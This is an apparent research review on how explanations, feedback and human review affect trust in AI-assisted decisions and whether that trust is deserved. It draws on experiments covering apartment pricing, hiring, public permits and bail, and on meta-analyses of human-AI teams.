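Some earlier research suggested that the effect would be larger. In *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues compared people with a computer system at predicting which jokes somebody would find funny. The system did better than strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on it. According to Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler's summary of the study, detailed explanations helped people understand how the system chose jokes, which raised their opinion of its performance. This supports the claim that understanding affects trust, but not the claim that it helps people judge when to follow a system.

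*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough test of that judgement. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its prediction alone or also the weight it gave to each fact. For typical apartments, the researchers chose examples where the two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

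In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model learned how it worked and were the best at guessing what it would predict. But their own price estimates were no closer to their model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, although following either model would have made them more accurate. They also said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, the results for guessing and following the model were the same, but the difference in confidence was not significant.

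The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights had the information needed to spot the mistake, but in each of the first two experiments they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't see them.

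Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was, and their later experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out apartments with strange layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. However, participants in at least the first three experiments received a flat fee, and people with money at stake might have studied the weights more carefully.

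Explanations of single answers had mixed effects too. Participants in a 2020 experiment by Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner classified film reviews and could see highlighted keywords or the system's confidence in its answer. Irlenbusch reports that these could reduce trust when the system's logic looked strange to people. But lower trust did not mean that people caught the errors. *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner's summary of the experiment, reports that people made up to six times as many mistakes by following wrong predictions as by ignoring right ones.

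In contrast, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The study used three datasets and a system about as accurate as the participants. On the two scores for appropriate reliance, people who react this way get better at taking good advice but worse at resisting bad advice.

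### Learning how often the system is right

Users who receive no explanation can still learn from results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with this kind of learning in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, first on their own and then after seeing the prediction of a model that was right about 79% of the time.

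Some participants saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, some saw a chart for the particular couple, and the rest saw no chart. Half the groups also found out after each prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date. Ahn and colleagues measured reliance, which they call behavioural trust, by how far people moved their own predictions towards the AI's (the "weight of advice"). They had expected both kinds of chart and the feedback to increase reliance.

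Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in each experiment. The charts had no reliable effect. All four comparisons between a chart and no chart gave positive estimates, of roughly 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, but only one was statistically significant. Taken together, the estimates look more like a small effect than none, though the effect depended on which predictions the researchers excluded for being already close to the AI's. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, therefore went a little too far in reporting that the study rejected the belief that people trust AI more when they understand how it reached a prediction.

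The benefit of feedback is a little surprising, since people in the early forecasting experiments avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes. Control may explain the difference. Participants in the speed-dating task could move as far towards the AI's prediction as they liked, while those in the early experiments had to choose between the model and a human. According to Irlenbusch, Filiz and colleagues also found in 2021 that experience and feedback made people less averse to algorithms in forecasting tasks.

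However, people who received feedback did not become much better at using the AI. Their errors fell significantly in only one of the two experiments. The share of predictions that overshot the AI's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%. For example, a person might start at 25%, see that the AI had predicted 50%, and finish at 75%. The share that moved away from the AI's prediction also rose, from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often did this after following the AI on one couple and finding that their own first guess had been better. A single bad result is weak evidence about a model that is right four times in five, so people were probably giving each outcome too much weight.

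*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) compared explanation with feedback on participants' own accuracy. This was the experiment in which "managers", played by online participants, overestimated their skill as recruiters. They chose which of two workers to hire, using each worker's gender and scores on two tasks, and earned money if the person they picked did better on a job test. An algorithm picked the better worker 66.9% of the time, and the managers 55.9%. The managers then chose whether to let the algorithm decide for them.

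The explanation was the algorithm's actual equation:

predicted job score = 2.6 + 0.33 × first task score + 0.39 × second task score − 0.35 if the worker is a man

Only 34.1% of managers delegated without extra information, and seeing the equation did not significantly change this. Of those who instead learned how many of their own choices had been correct, 49.8% delegated. The increase came from managers who would do better by delegating, so the feedback made reliance more appropriate as well as more common. The published version of *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* reaches the same conclusions about explanation and feedback.

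The workers could choose whether the algorithm or a manager would decide if they were hired. Showing them the equation raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46.7% to 50.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase of about four points was almost the same size as the one in the bicycle experiment. When workers instead learned that the algorithm did not use their gender, 59.1% chose it, so improving the algorithm's rule increased its appeal more than explaining the existing one. An equation that openly takes points off men may also give some people a reason to object.

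### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation helps a person judge an answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 answers right, and nine in ten of its explanations sound convincing, whether or not the answer is right. Someone who accepts only answers with convincing explanations will accept 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. That is still 80% right, so the explanations have added confidence but not accuracy. If only three in ten explanations for wrong answers sounded convincing, the same person would accept 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, or 92% right.

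Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the general relationship:

odds that a convincing answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers that sound convincing ÷ share of wrong answers that sound convincing)

In the first case the fraction is 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. In the second case it is 3, which raises the odds to 12 to 1. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Such explanations persuade people without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

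Even an accurate explanation of a model can fail to help people spot its mistakes. The weights in the apartment experiments described the model accurately, and the mistake about bathrooms was visible in them. But to catch it, people had to notice that the apartment was unusual, remember that the model didn't consider the number of bedrooms, and work out that its estimate must be too high. Users who know how a model works still have to judge whether it works well in a particular case, and that takes knowledge of the subject. In a study by Wang and Yin that Ahn and colleagues discuss, none of the four types of explanation helped people with little knowledge of the subject judge when to trust the model. Two types helped more knowledgeable people, but only modestly.

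People who can't judge a system's reasons may instead judge it by how much it agrees with them. According to Ahn and colleagues, Lu and Yin found that people often do this when they get little feedback on a model's performance. An explanation that repeats what a user already believes could then raise trust most when the user and the system make the same mistake. None of the participants in the speed-dating experiments reported difficulty understanding the AI, yet the charts did not improve their predictions. Finding an explanation easy to follow is therefore a poor sign that someone has learned anything useful from it.

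Companies may also choose explanations because they persuade. A hotel website could support a recommendation with the best comments from its reviews and leave out the worst, without printing anything false. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) presents a procedure for testing how much harm this does. Researchers first ask users about their preferences and take features of each item from its reviews. They then test whether positively or negatively slanted explanations lead people to choose recommendations that suit them less well. A procedure like this can detect explanations that work as advertising, which would probably score well on a questionnaire about trust.

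### Chatbots that show sources, doubts or reasoning

Chatbots rarely show users a graph of weights or a record of past accuracy on similar questions. Users instead see sources, expressions of doubt and sometimes written reasoning, any of which could persuade them without informing them. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted legal authorities made up by an AI system.

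*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined how users respond to such features in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections and ran until 2025. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained something the user could check and the user engaged with it. Chatbots appealed to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of these answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%, although the saved records may lack some links that users saw.

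Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. Most of the features, including appeals to authority and expressions of doubt, were associated with more questions and more disputes. Expressions of doubt were the only feature more closely associated with questions than with disputes across all topics, and only slightly. Among people looking for information, visible reasoning was more closely associated with disputes than with questions. Reading the reasoning may have helped these users find mistakes, but their original questions may also have been harder. Biswas and Lin point out that the displayed reasoning does not reveal the computation inside the model.

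These records cannot show whether users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so a user who disputed one may have been mistaken. The records also don't include clicks on links or searches elsewhere. An AI model classified the users' messages to produce the figures, and one person checked a sample of its classifications and mostly agreed with them.

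Controlled experiments can answer the question better, and Biswas and Lin summarise some with mixed results. Wording that expresses uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model, but people who become more cautious will also reject more of its correct answers. Citations can increase trust even when the source gives the claim little support. Access to the sources themselves may help people identify incorrect answers, and this finding is the most direct evidence here that transparency can improve judgement. The benefit depends on people opening a source and comparing it with the answer, which takes time that many users hoped the chatbot would save.

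## Do the people affected by a decision trust it more when a human takes part?

Unlike chatbot users, who can open the sources or ask again, people who apply for a visa or a school place usually can't influence the system that helps decide their case, and may never see what it recommended. At most, a letter or website tells them that a human takes part in the decision. For these applicants, the claim that human involvement increases trust means that people who read this statement should trust the decision more than people who don't.

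The size of the effect depends partly on whether researchers measured trust, perceived fairness or people's choice between two systems.

### Being told that a human is still involved

The experiment by Naomi Aoki that Laux cites is the most direct test. Aoki asked people in Japan online about nursing care plans drawn up with the help of AI, and tested the effect of assuring them that "humans are still in the decision loop" (the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news* announced the study's publication). According to a summary in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), this assurance significantly increased people's trust. A statistically significant increase may still be small.

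In *Trust in artificial intelligence*, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025) describe a larger experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary. Participants read about imaginary decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One group read that humans were involved, and the other that an automated system supported the decisions. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more in every field except investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, had few worries about privacy or had an open personality.

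People may make an exception for investment because they see choosing investments as calculation, to which a person adds little. Nagtegaal found a similar pattern among public employees in 2021. They thought human decisions were fairer than algorithmic ones for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and the reverse for simple tasks.

The Hungarian experiment compared human involvement with automation, so it can't show how much trust returns when an organisation keeps the automated system and adds a person. Neither experiment made people give anything up to have a human involved, although a human reviewer costs money and takes time.

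### What people would give up for a human

In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing permits and asked which they preferred (*Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). Each person compared five pairs of systems for work visas, then five for residents' parking permits. Each person saw one of two parking policies. One gave out permits by location and left officials little discretion, while the other went by need and caring responsibilities and left officials a lot.

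Every system used an algorithm and had six features, including its accuracy, its cost and how much of the decision the algorithm made. A computer set each feature at random and independently of the others. In this kind of study, called a conjoint experiment, the random mixing lets researchers work out how much each feature matters. Systems with a very accurate algorithm are, on average, just as likely as the rest to be expensive or to allow appeals, so if people choose them more often, accuracy must be the reason.

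The weight of a feature is then a simple difference:

weight = share of systems chosen with the feature − share chosen with the reference version

In the visa task, for example, people were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a system that was 99% accurate than one that was 80% accurate. Assuming every version appeared equally often, they chose about 59% of the more accurate systems and 41% of the less accurate ones. By the same calculation, they chose about 52% of the systems in which an official made three-quarters of the decision and 48% of those in which the algorithm made all of it.

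These were the main weights, in percentage points:

| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Each application costs £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
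| No information is available about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Official makes 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Official makes 50% of the decision instead of none | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Human involvement mattered much less than accuracy or cost. For visas, having an official make three-quarters of the decision had a weight of 4 points, compared with 8 for raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Horvath and colleagues mark results as significant from p < 0.1, but of the nine weights for human involvement, only that 4-point weight meets the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Human involvement had even smaller effects on how fair participants rated each system, and none of those effects meets the 0.05 threshold.

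For parking permits based on need, Horvath and colleagues conclude that people preferred to limit the official's share to 25%. The evidence for this limit is weak, because the 4-point weight supporting it meets only the looser threshold. But larger shares clearly didn't attract many people either, even though this policy left the most to an official's judgement.

They had also expected a human to make up for a system's faults, but found little sign of this. People did not want officials most when the algorithm was least accurate, as they should have if they valued officials for catching its errors. In the one clear exception, under the policy with little discretion, people objected less to a £100 parking permit when an official made most of the decision, perhaps because they accepted that staff cost money.

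The weights depend on how far each feature varied. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy removes 19 of every 20 errors, and going from £10 to £1,000 multiplies the cost by a hundred. Smaller changes in accuracy or cost would have looked less important compared with human involvement. It also matters who pays, and the article is inconsistent about this. Its list of features describes a cost to the applicant, while its sample screen for the visa task shows a cost to the government.

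The wording probably made human involvement look less important than it is. Even in the fully automated version, participants read that an administrator "processes the application" and that the algorithm made 100% of the decision. Every version therefore included a person, and the experiment varied how much that person decided. It is also hard to picture an official making 25% of one decision.

An average weight near zero could mean that nobody cares, or that people who want a human cancel out people who don't. Participants showed some disagreement of this kind about visas. Those who preferred dealing with officials in person or by phone chose 47% of the systems with no human share in the decision and 54% of those with a 75% share. Those who preferred an app showed no such preference for human involvement. Knowledge about AI made no significant difference, unlike in the Hungarian experiment.

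The right to appeal had a weight of 9 to 12 points, at least twice that of any amount of human involvement. Applicants apparently care more about being able to challenge a decision than about who makes it. The right to appeal is also the only feature that lets applicants act, so of the features it is the most similar to a forecaster's power to adjust a number.

### How much a human has to do

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described the human's work in more detail. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly gave each of them one of four descriptions of how an authority reaches its decisions:

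- Human only. An official studies the case material and decides.
- High involvement. An algorithm assesses the case, and the official always makes a separate analysis before deciding.
- Low involvement. An algorithm assesses the case, and the official usually decides on that basis alone, making a separate analysis only sometimes.
- Machine only. The algorithm decides, and no official can override it.

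Each person read the same kind of description for three different decisions. In the first, police decide whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons. In the others, a school board decides whom to admit, and an immigration officer decides where to settle refugees so that they are likely to find work. Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the result of any case. The average ratings were:

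| Decision | Human only | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee settlement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

People thought an algorithm combined with a thorough human analysis was the fairest procedure and an algorithm alone the least fair. The gap was a moderate 0.56 points, and even the algorithm alone scored above the midpoint of the scale. People rated an algorithm with low human involvement about as fair as a human working without an algorithm. An authority could therefore let an algorithm settle most cases without appearing less fair, on average, than it does now.

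Even an official who usually follows the algorithm seems to reassure people a little. Over all three decisions combined, this arrangement scored 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant for police searches or refugee settlement when each was analyzed separately.

Participants also rated how accurate they thought each procedure was, although the descriptions included no information about accuracy. They expected high involvement to be the most accurate, which explains a considerable part of its advantage over a human alone. Expected accuracy doesn't explain why people disliked full automation, because they thought the machine was less fair than the human even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that fear of mistakes is only part of why people object to full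 automation.

Human involvement may have mattered more here than in the British experiment partly because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's American participants had to guess how accurate each procedure was, and many apparently took the official's work as a sign of accuracy. The British participants read an accuracy figure for every algorithm, so they had less need to guess. They also weighed the official's involvement against five other features, while the American participants read about little else.

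The American sample was not representative, since 63% of participants were men and most had a university degree. Men and people with more education also gave higher fairness ratings, so the scores for the general population might be lower. Comparisons between the four procedures are more reliable than the scores, because participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions.

### Which human?

For police searches, an officer working alone seemed no fairer than a machine working alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses of authority, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. A whole board made the school decision, which may also have made the human procedure look fairer in that case. The researchers didn't design the experiment to test either explanation.

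Other studies indicate that people compare the algorithm with the particular human who would replace it. Miller and Keiser (2021) found that Black participants who saw a picture suggesting that few Black people worked for the local police preferred red-light cameras to a police officer for traffic control. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students considered an algorithm's university admissions decisions to be fairer and less biased than a committee's.

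Women applying for jobs sometimes react similarly. Irlenbusch describes research by Pethig and Kroenung in which women were more likely to choose evaluation by an algorithm when the alternative was a man, because they expected the algorithm to be more objective. Irlenbusch also describes a field experiment by Avery and colleagues on recruitment for technology jobs. Telling candidates that AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men, closing the gap in completion rates.

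A promise that a human will make the final decision could worry these applicants. The claim that a human reviewer reassures people holds only if they trust the reviewer at least as much as they trust the system. Their trust in the system may be misplaced, since an algorithm trained on biased decisions may repeat the bias.

### More trust, less control

People can come to trust an institution more while feeling that they have less control over it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found this in an experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short texts, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described how officials do the work now. Others described AI doing routine parts of it and explained the advantages. The rest gave these advantages along with a warning about the government becoming dependent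 on AI, decisions that people could not fully contest, or AI being hard to scrutinise.

Trust in government averaged 3.21 after people read texts about officials and 3.71 after they read texts about AI and its benefits. But people who read about AI and its benefits also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Wuttke and colleagues measured loss of control by asking, for example, whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives.

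The rise in trust doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that people trust a decision more when a human makes it, because the texts about AI promised improvements and the texts about officials did not. One of the two questions on trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so promising faster service would probably raise the score whether AI or officials provided it. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of the promise, researchers would need another group that read about officials achieving the same improvements.

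Adding any one of the warnings reversed the gain and lowered trust below its level for the texts about officials, even though participants still read about the benefits. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 for the texts about officials to between 5.36 and 5.43 for the texts with a warning. Between 66% and 71% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues think governments may therefore face "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support for AI, wider use makes its drawbacks more visible, and trust then falls. The experiment can't show this change over time, because each person took part once and read the warnings as statements of fact. Participants in the main study spent a median of six and a half minutes on the whole survey.

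The warning about contesting decisions fits the British permit experiment, in which systems without an appeal were unpopular. The later experiment shows that people feel less in control when AI takes over routine work, but none of its texts described AI working under a human reviewer, so it didn't test whether a reviewer would restore their sense of control. A reviewer whom applicants can't contact might not, because they could see the reviewer as one more anonymous force.

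### What people tell surveys

Surveys mostly find that people want a human to have the final say. Pickering and colleagues cite work by Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), in which the British public strongly preferred AI that analyses information or makes a recommendation while an official decides. It also found that people trusted AI almost as much as human experts to produce efficient results, so here too, doubts about accuracy can't be the whole reason for wanting a human.

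Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in the UK and Japan, asking separately about simple administrative tasks and complex decisions. People in both countries were fairly open to AI for simple tasks but less supportive of it for complex decisions. Support was generally higher in Japan, though people there were more cautious, and opinion in the UK was more divided along political lines. People who trusted their government supported its use of AI more, as did those who saw benefits in AI and felt confident with digital technology.

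The link with trust in government makes it harder to tell whether human involvement itself increases trust. People who trust the government may accept its AI with or without a human reviewer, while those who distrust it may see the reviewer as just another official. The survey can't show whether this is the case, because it measured people's attitudes at the same time and didn't change any of them.

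Such answers may not predict behaviour. Survey questions about human oversight rarely mention a cost, and most people will accept a safeguard that appears to be free. In the permit experiment, which included costs and other features, human involvement changed choices by only a few percentage points. The survey questions are also vague, so one person asked about "complex decisions" may think of a prison sentence and another of a planning application.

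The people affected often have no way to act on their preference. A dissatisfied bank customer can switch banks, but anyone who wants a British visa has to apply to the Home Office. Their attitudes could still affect whether they appeal, comply or apply at all, but none of the experiments on public decisions recorded these. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research from 2015 showing that studies like theirs can predict real behaviour very well when people compare options with different features. That finding supports the permit experiment more than it supports asking about human oversight on its own.

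Job applicants can choose not to apply. Irlenbusch and colleagues found in 2026 that involving AI in the evaluation of candidates reduced the number of applications, especially from less competitive women. Keppeler found in 2024 that candidates were less interested in public-sector jobs after learning that AI had been used to identify them. By contrast, Avery and colleagues found that female applicants were more likely to finish applying when they expected AI. All three studies varied what candidates heard about AI, but none tested whether adding a human reviewer to the AI makes people more willing to apply.

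### When a human overrides the score

In most of these experiments, people judged a procedure in general. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) instead examines what happens when someone learns the score an algorithm gave them and another person then overrides it.

Suppose an algorithm rates a borrower as unlikely to repay, and a lender who has seen the rating gives her the loan anyway. She needs to know about the rating to see that the lender had a reason to refuse and chose to trust her. According to Irlenbusch's summary of the research, people who know their score see such an override as a genuine act of kindness.

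Bauer and Gill found that people interpreted the motives for overriding a score differently depending on whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Partly for this reason, only algorithmic scores led to self-fulfilling prophecies when disclosed, meaning that the predictions came true because people knew about them and acted accordingly. A borrower may, for example, try harder to repay if she feels that a lender trusted her despite a poor score.

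A better algorithm could not easily supply this benefit, because the borrower's gratitude depends on a person having had a choice. But she must know both her score and that someone departed from it, not just that a human took part. Applicants whose reviewers agree with the algorithm get no such signal, and an applicant whom a reviewer rejected after the algorithm approved her would hardly see the override as kind. A kind decision may also be wrong. Bauer and Gill warn that disclosing scores without other measures can have considerable side effects, including on how far people defer to algorithms.

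### A sentence about a human

In the experiments on public decisions, participants only read a description. They never met the official, watched the official work or learned whether the official had corrected anything. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) shows that a description alone can affect trust. People judged the same assessments to be less fair and less trustworthy when they believed that an algorithm had made them.

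In-Mind's psychology article *Human oversight of AI* gives several reasons why a human's presence may reassure people. They may expect the human to prevent bad results, consider their circumstances, explain the decision or change it when they object. They may also want somebody to be accountable. Any of these expectations can be wrong. For example, a doctor may approve an AI system's diagnosis without making it more accurate, understand it no better than the patient does, or have no power to change it. The article adds that a human with a purely symbolic role can still make an automated process feel more familiar.

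People pay some attention to what the human is supposed to do. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, an official who always made a separate analysis scored 0.36 points higher for fairness than one who sometimes did. This is a reason to describe a reviewer's duties in detail, but an authority could publish a description of a thorough official and employ a less thorough one. Applicants would be unlikely to notice, because each sees only one decision.

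A better test would vary the description and the reviewer's actual work separately. Some patients would hear about a careful doctor and have one, some would hear the same but have a doctor who approves everything, and others would hear nothing about a doctor. Researchers would then follow the patients for long enough to see whether those with the careless doctor lost trust as mistakes emerged. Until someone does this, the evidence covers only how people respond to being told about a human. A hospital could halve the time its doctors spend checking each diagnosis and keep the same leaflet, and these experiments give no reason to expect its patients to trust it less. Researchers have to measure separately whether the doctors catch any errors.

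## Is the added trust deserved?

A doctor who checks an AI system's diagnoses may catch some of its mistakes, but she may also overrule it when it is right. If she introduces more errors than she corrects, patients have no good reason to feel safer because of her.

Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications for a benefit, 900 of them correctly. An official reviews every refusal, catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones:

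- Errors caught: 40% of 100 = 40
- Correct refusals overturned: 5% of 900 = 45
- Net effect of the review: 40 − 45 = −5

The decisions were 90% right before the review and 89.5% right after it, although the official left 95% of the correct refusals alone. Correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a low rate of mistakes among them adds up. Review makes decisions more accurate only if:

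share of errors caught ÷ share of correct outputs overturned > number of correct outputs ÷ number of errors

The official's ratio is 8, and she needs more than 9 to improve on the system. If the system were right only 70% of the time, she would catch 120 errors and overturn 35 correct refusals. At 98%, she would catch 8 errors and overturn 49 correct refusals. The same person can therefore make a poor system more accurate and a good one less accurate. A simpler test for yes-or-no decisions is whether more than half of the overrides are right. In the original example, 40 of her 85 overrides were right, or 47%.

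This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone did twice as much harm as wrongly paying someone, the 40 corrections would outweigh the 45 new mistakes, and the agency would have a good reason to keep its reviewer. It would still have to weigh that benefit against her salary and the delay.

### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers calculated 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores. This allows comparison between experiments that used different measures, such as accuracy and quality.

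On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company that only compares assisted staff with unassisted staff will conclude that the combination works, and may never notice that the AI alone would have done better.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

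| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 answers, people working with the AI gave four fewer correct answers than the AI alone on hotel reviews and 17 more on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion, but they did not test this explanation.

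Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although chance could explain that gain. These findings are quite relevant to human review, because reviewing a decision is a choice between fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems studied a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. But results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or bank.

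These were the findings in 2024, mostly from older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, yet the results are similar:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
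| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The 2026 analysis covers 420 papers, but most don't include a test of the AI alone, so the second comparison uses only 54 experiments. Leaving out eight with unusual results reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. AI agents also did nearly all the paper searching and data extraction. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

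The new analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models weaker than the best ones available in 2026. If newer models beat people at more tasks, there will be more tasks of the kind where adding a person has lowered performance.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. The explanations may have improved people's judgement, but they would have had the same effect if they merely led people to accept more advice and the advice was usually right.

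### Reviewers with real decisions to make

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a field experiment with a non-profit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in deprived rural schools. Applicants answer six essay questions, and graders mark each answer from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. The non-profit invites anyone with a total of at least 18 to a day of interviews and exercises, where other staff decide who gets an offer.

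The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three procedures. In the first, trained human graders did the grading, and in the second, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did it. In the third, a human grader marked each answer, saw GPT-4's grade, and could then change her own. The staff who ran the interview day didn't know which procedure had selected each candidate.

| Share of applicants | Human graders | Human graders with AI | AI alone |
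|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the interview day | 59.3% | 65.3% | 88.8% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.5% | 38.0% |
| Accepted the offer | 14.9% | 16.8% | 25.8% |

(The figures for the two procedures with AI add the estimated effect of each to the human graders' average.)

The AI alone led to significantly more hires than either of the other procedures. Chance could explain all the differences in this table between human graders with and without AI.

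GPT-4 graded generously, and inviting more people turns up more good candidates. But by the table's figures, about 43% of the people it invited received an offer, compared with 35% of those the human graders invited. Its candidates were also more likely to receive offers when Awuah and colleagues compared only the top-ranked applicants from each procedure, though there the AI alone did not do significantly better than graders with AI. Its advantage over graders with AI may therefore depend largely on its generous grading. That generosity helped an organisation that leaves posts empty when it finds too few good candidates, but an employer with a fixed number of interview places might gain less.

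When GPT-4's grade differed from theirs, the graders overrode it 80.6% of the time. They overrode 87% of its higher grades but only 45% of its lower ones. Grading with GPT-4's help also took 13% to 17% longer.

The graders did not apply a consistent standard that might have justified overriding GPT-4. When two of them marked the same answer, they agreed only 44% of the time, while GPT-4's repeated marks matched about 80% of the time. The graders also overrode GPT-4 more often on essays that applicants had written with AI, although the rubric did not tell them to penalise this. Irlenbusch, summarising a 2026 version of the study, attributes the poor results of assisted grading to people reverting to idiosyncratic standards.

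People ran the interview day in all three groups, so they still chose the teachers. The experiment therefore supports using human judgement later in the process, but it does not test a process without any. It also measured who was hired, not how well they taught.

Restaurant inspectors in the United States did no better with their freedom to override an algorithm. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, tested two algorithms that predicted where inspectors would find hygiene violations. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other also learned from customer reviews on Yelp. Both predicted well, but the inspectors' decisions did not improve, because they often inspected other restaurants instead. Some did so with the department's other goals in mind, which could be a good reason to depart from a prediction, but the inspectors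 did not substantially improve on those goals either.

Bail decisions are harder to assess. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to address this problem. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. But the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges evidently have knowledge that the algorithm lacks, so abolishing overrides would prevent their corrections as well as the other judges' mistakes.

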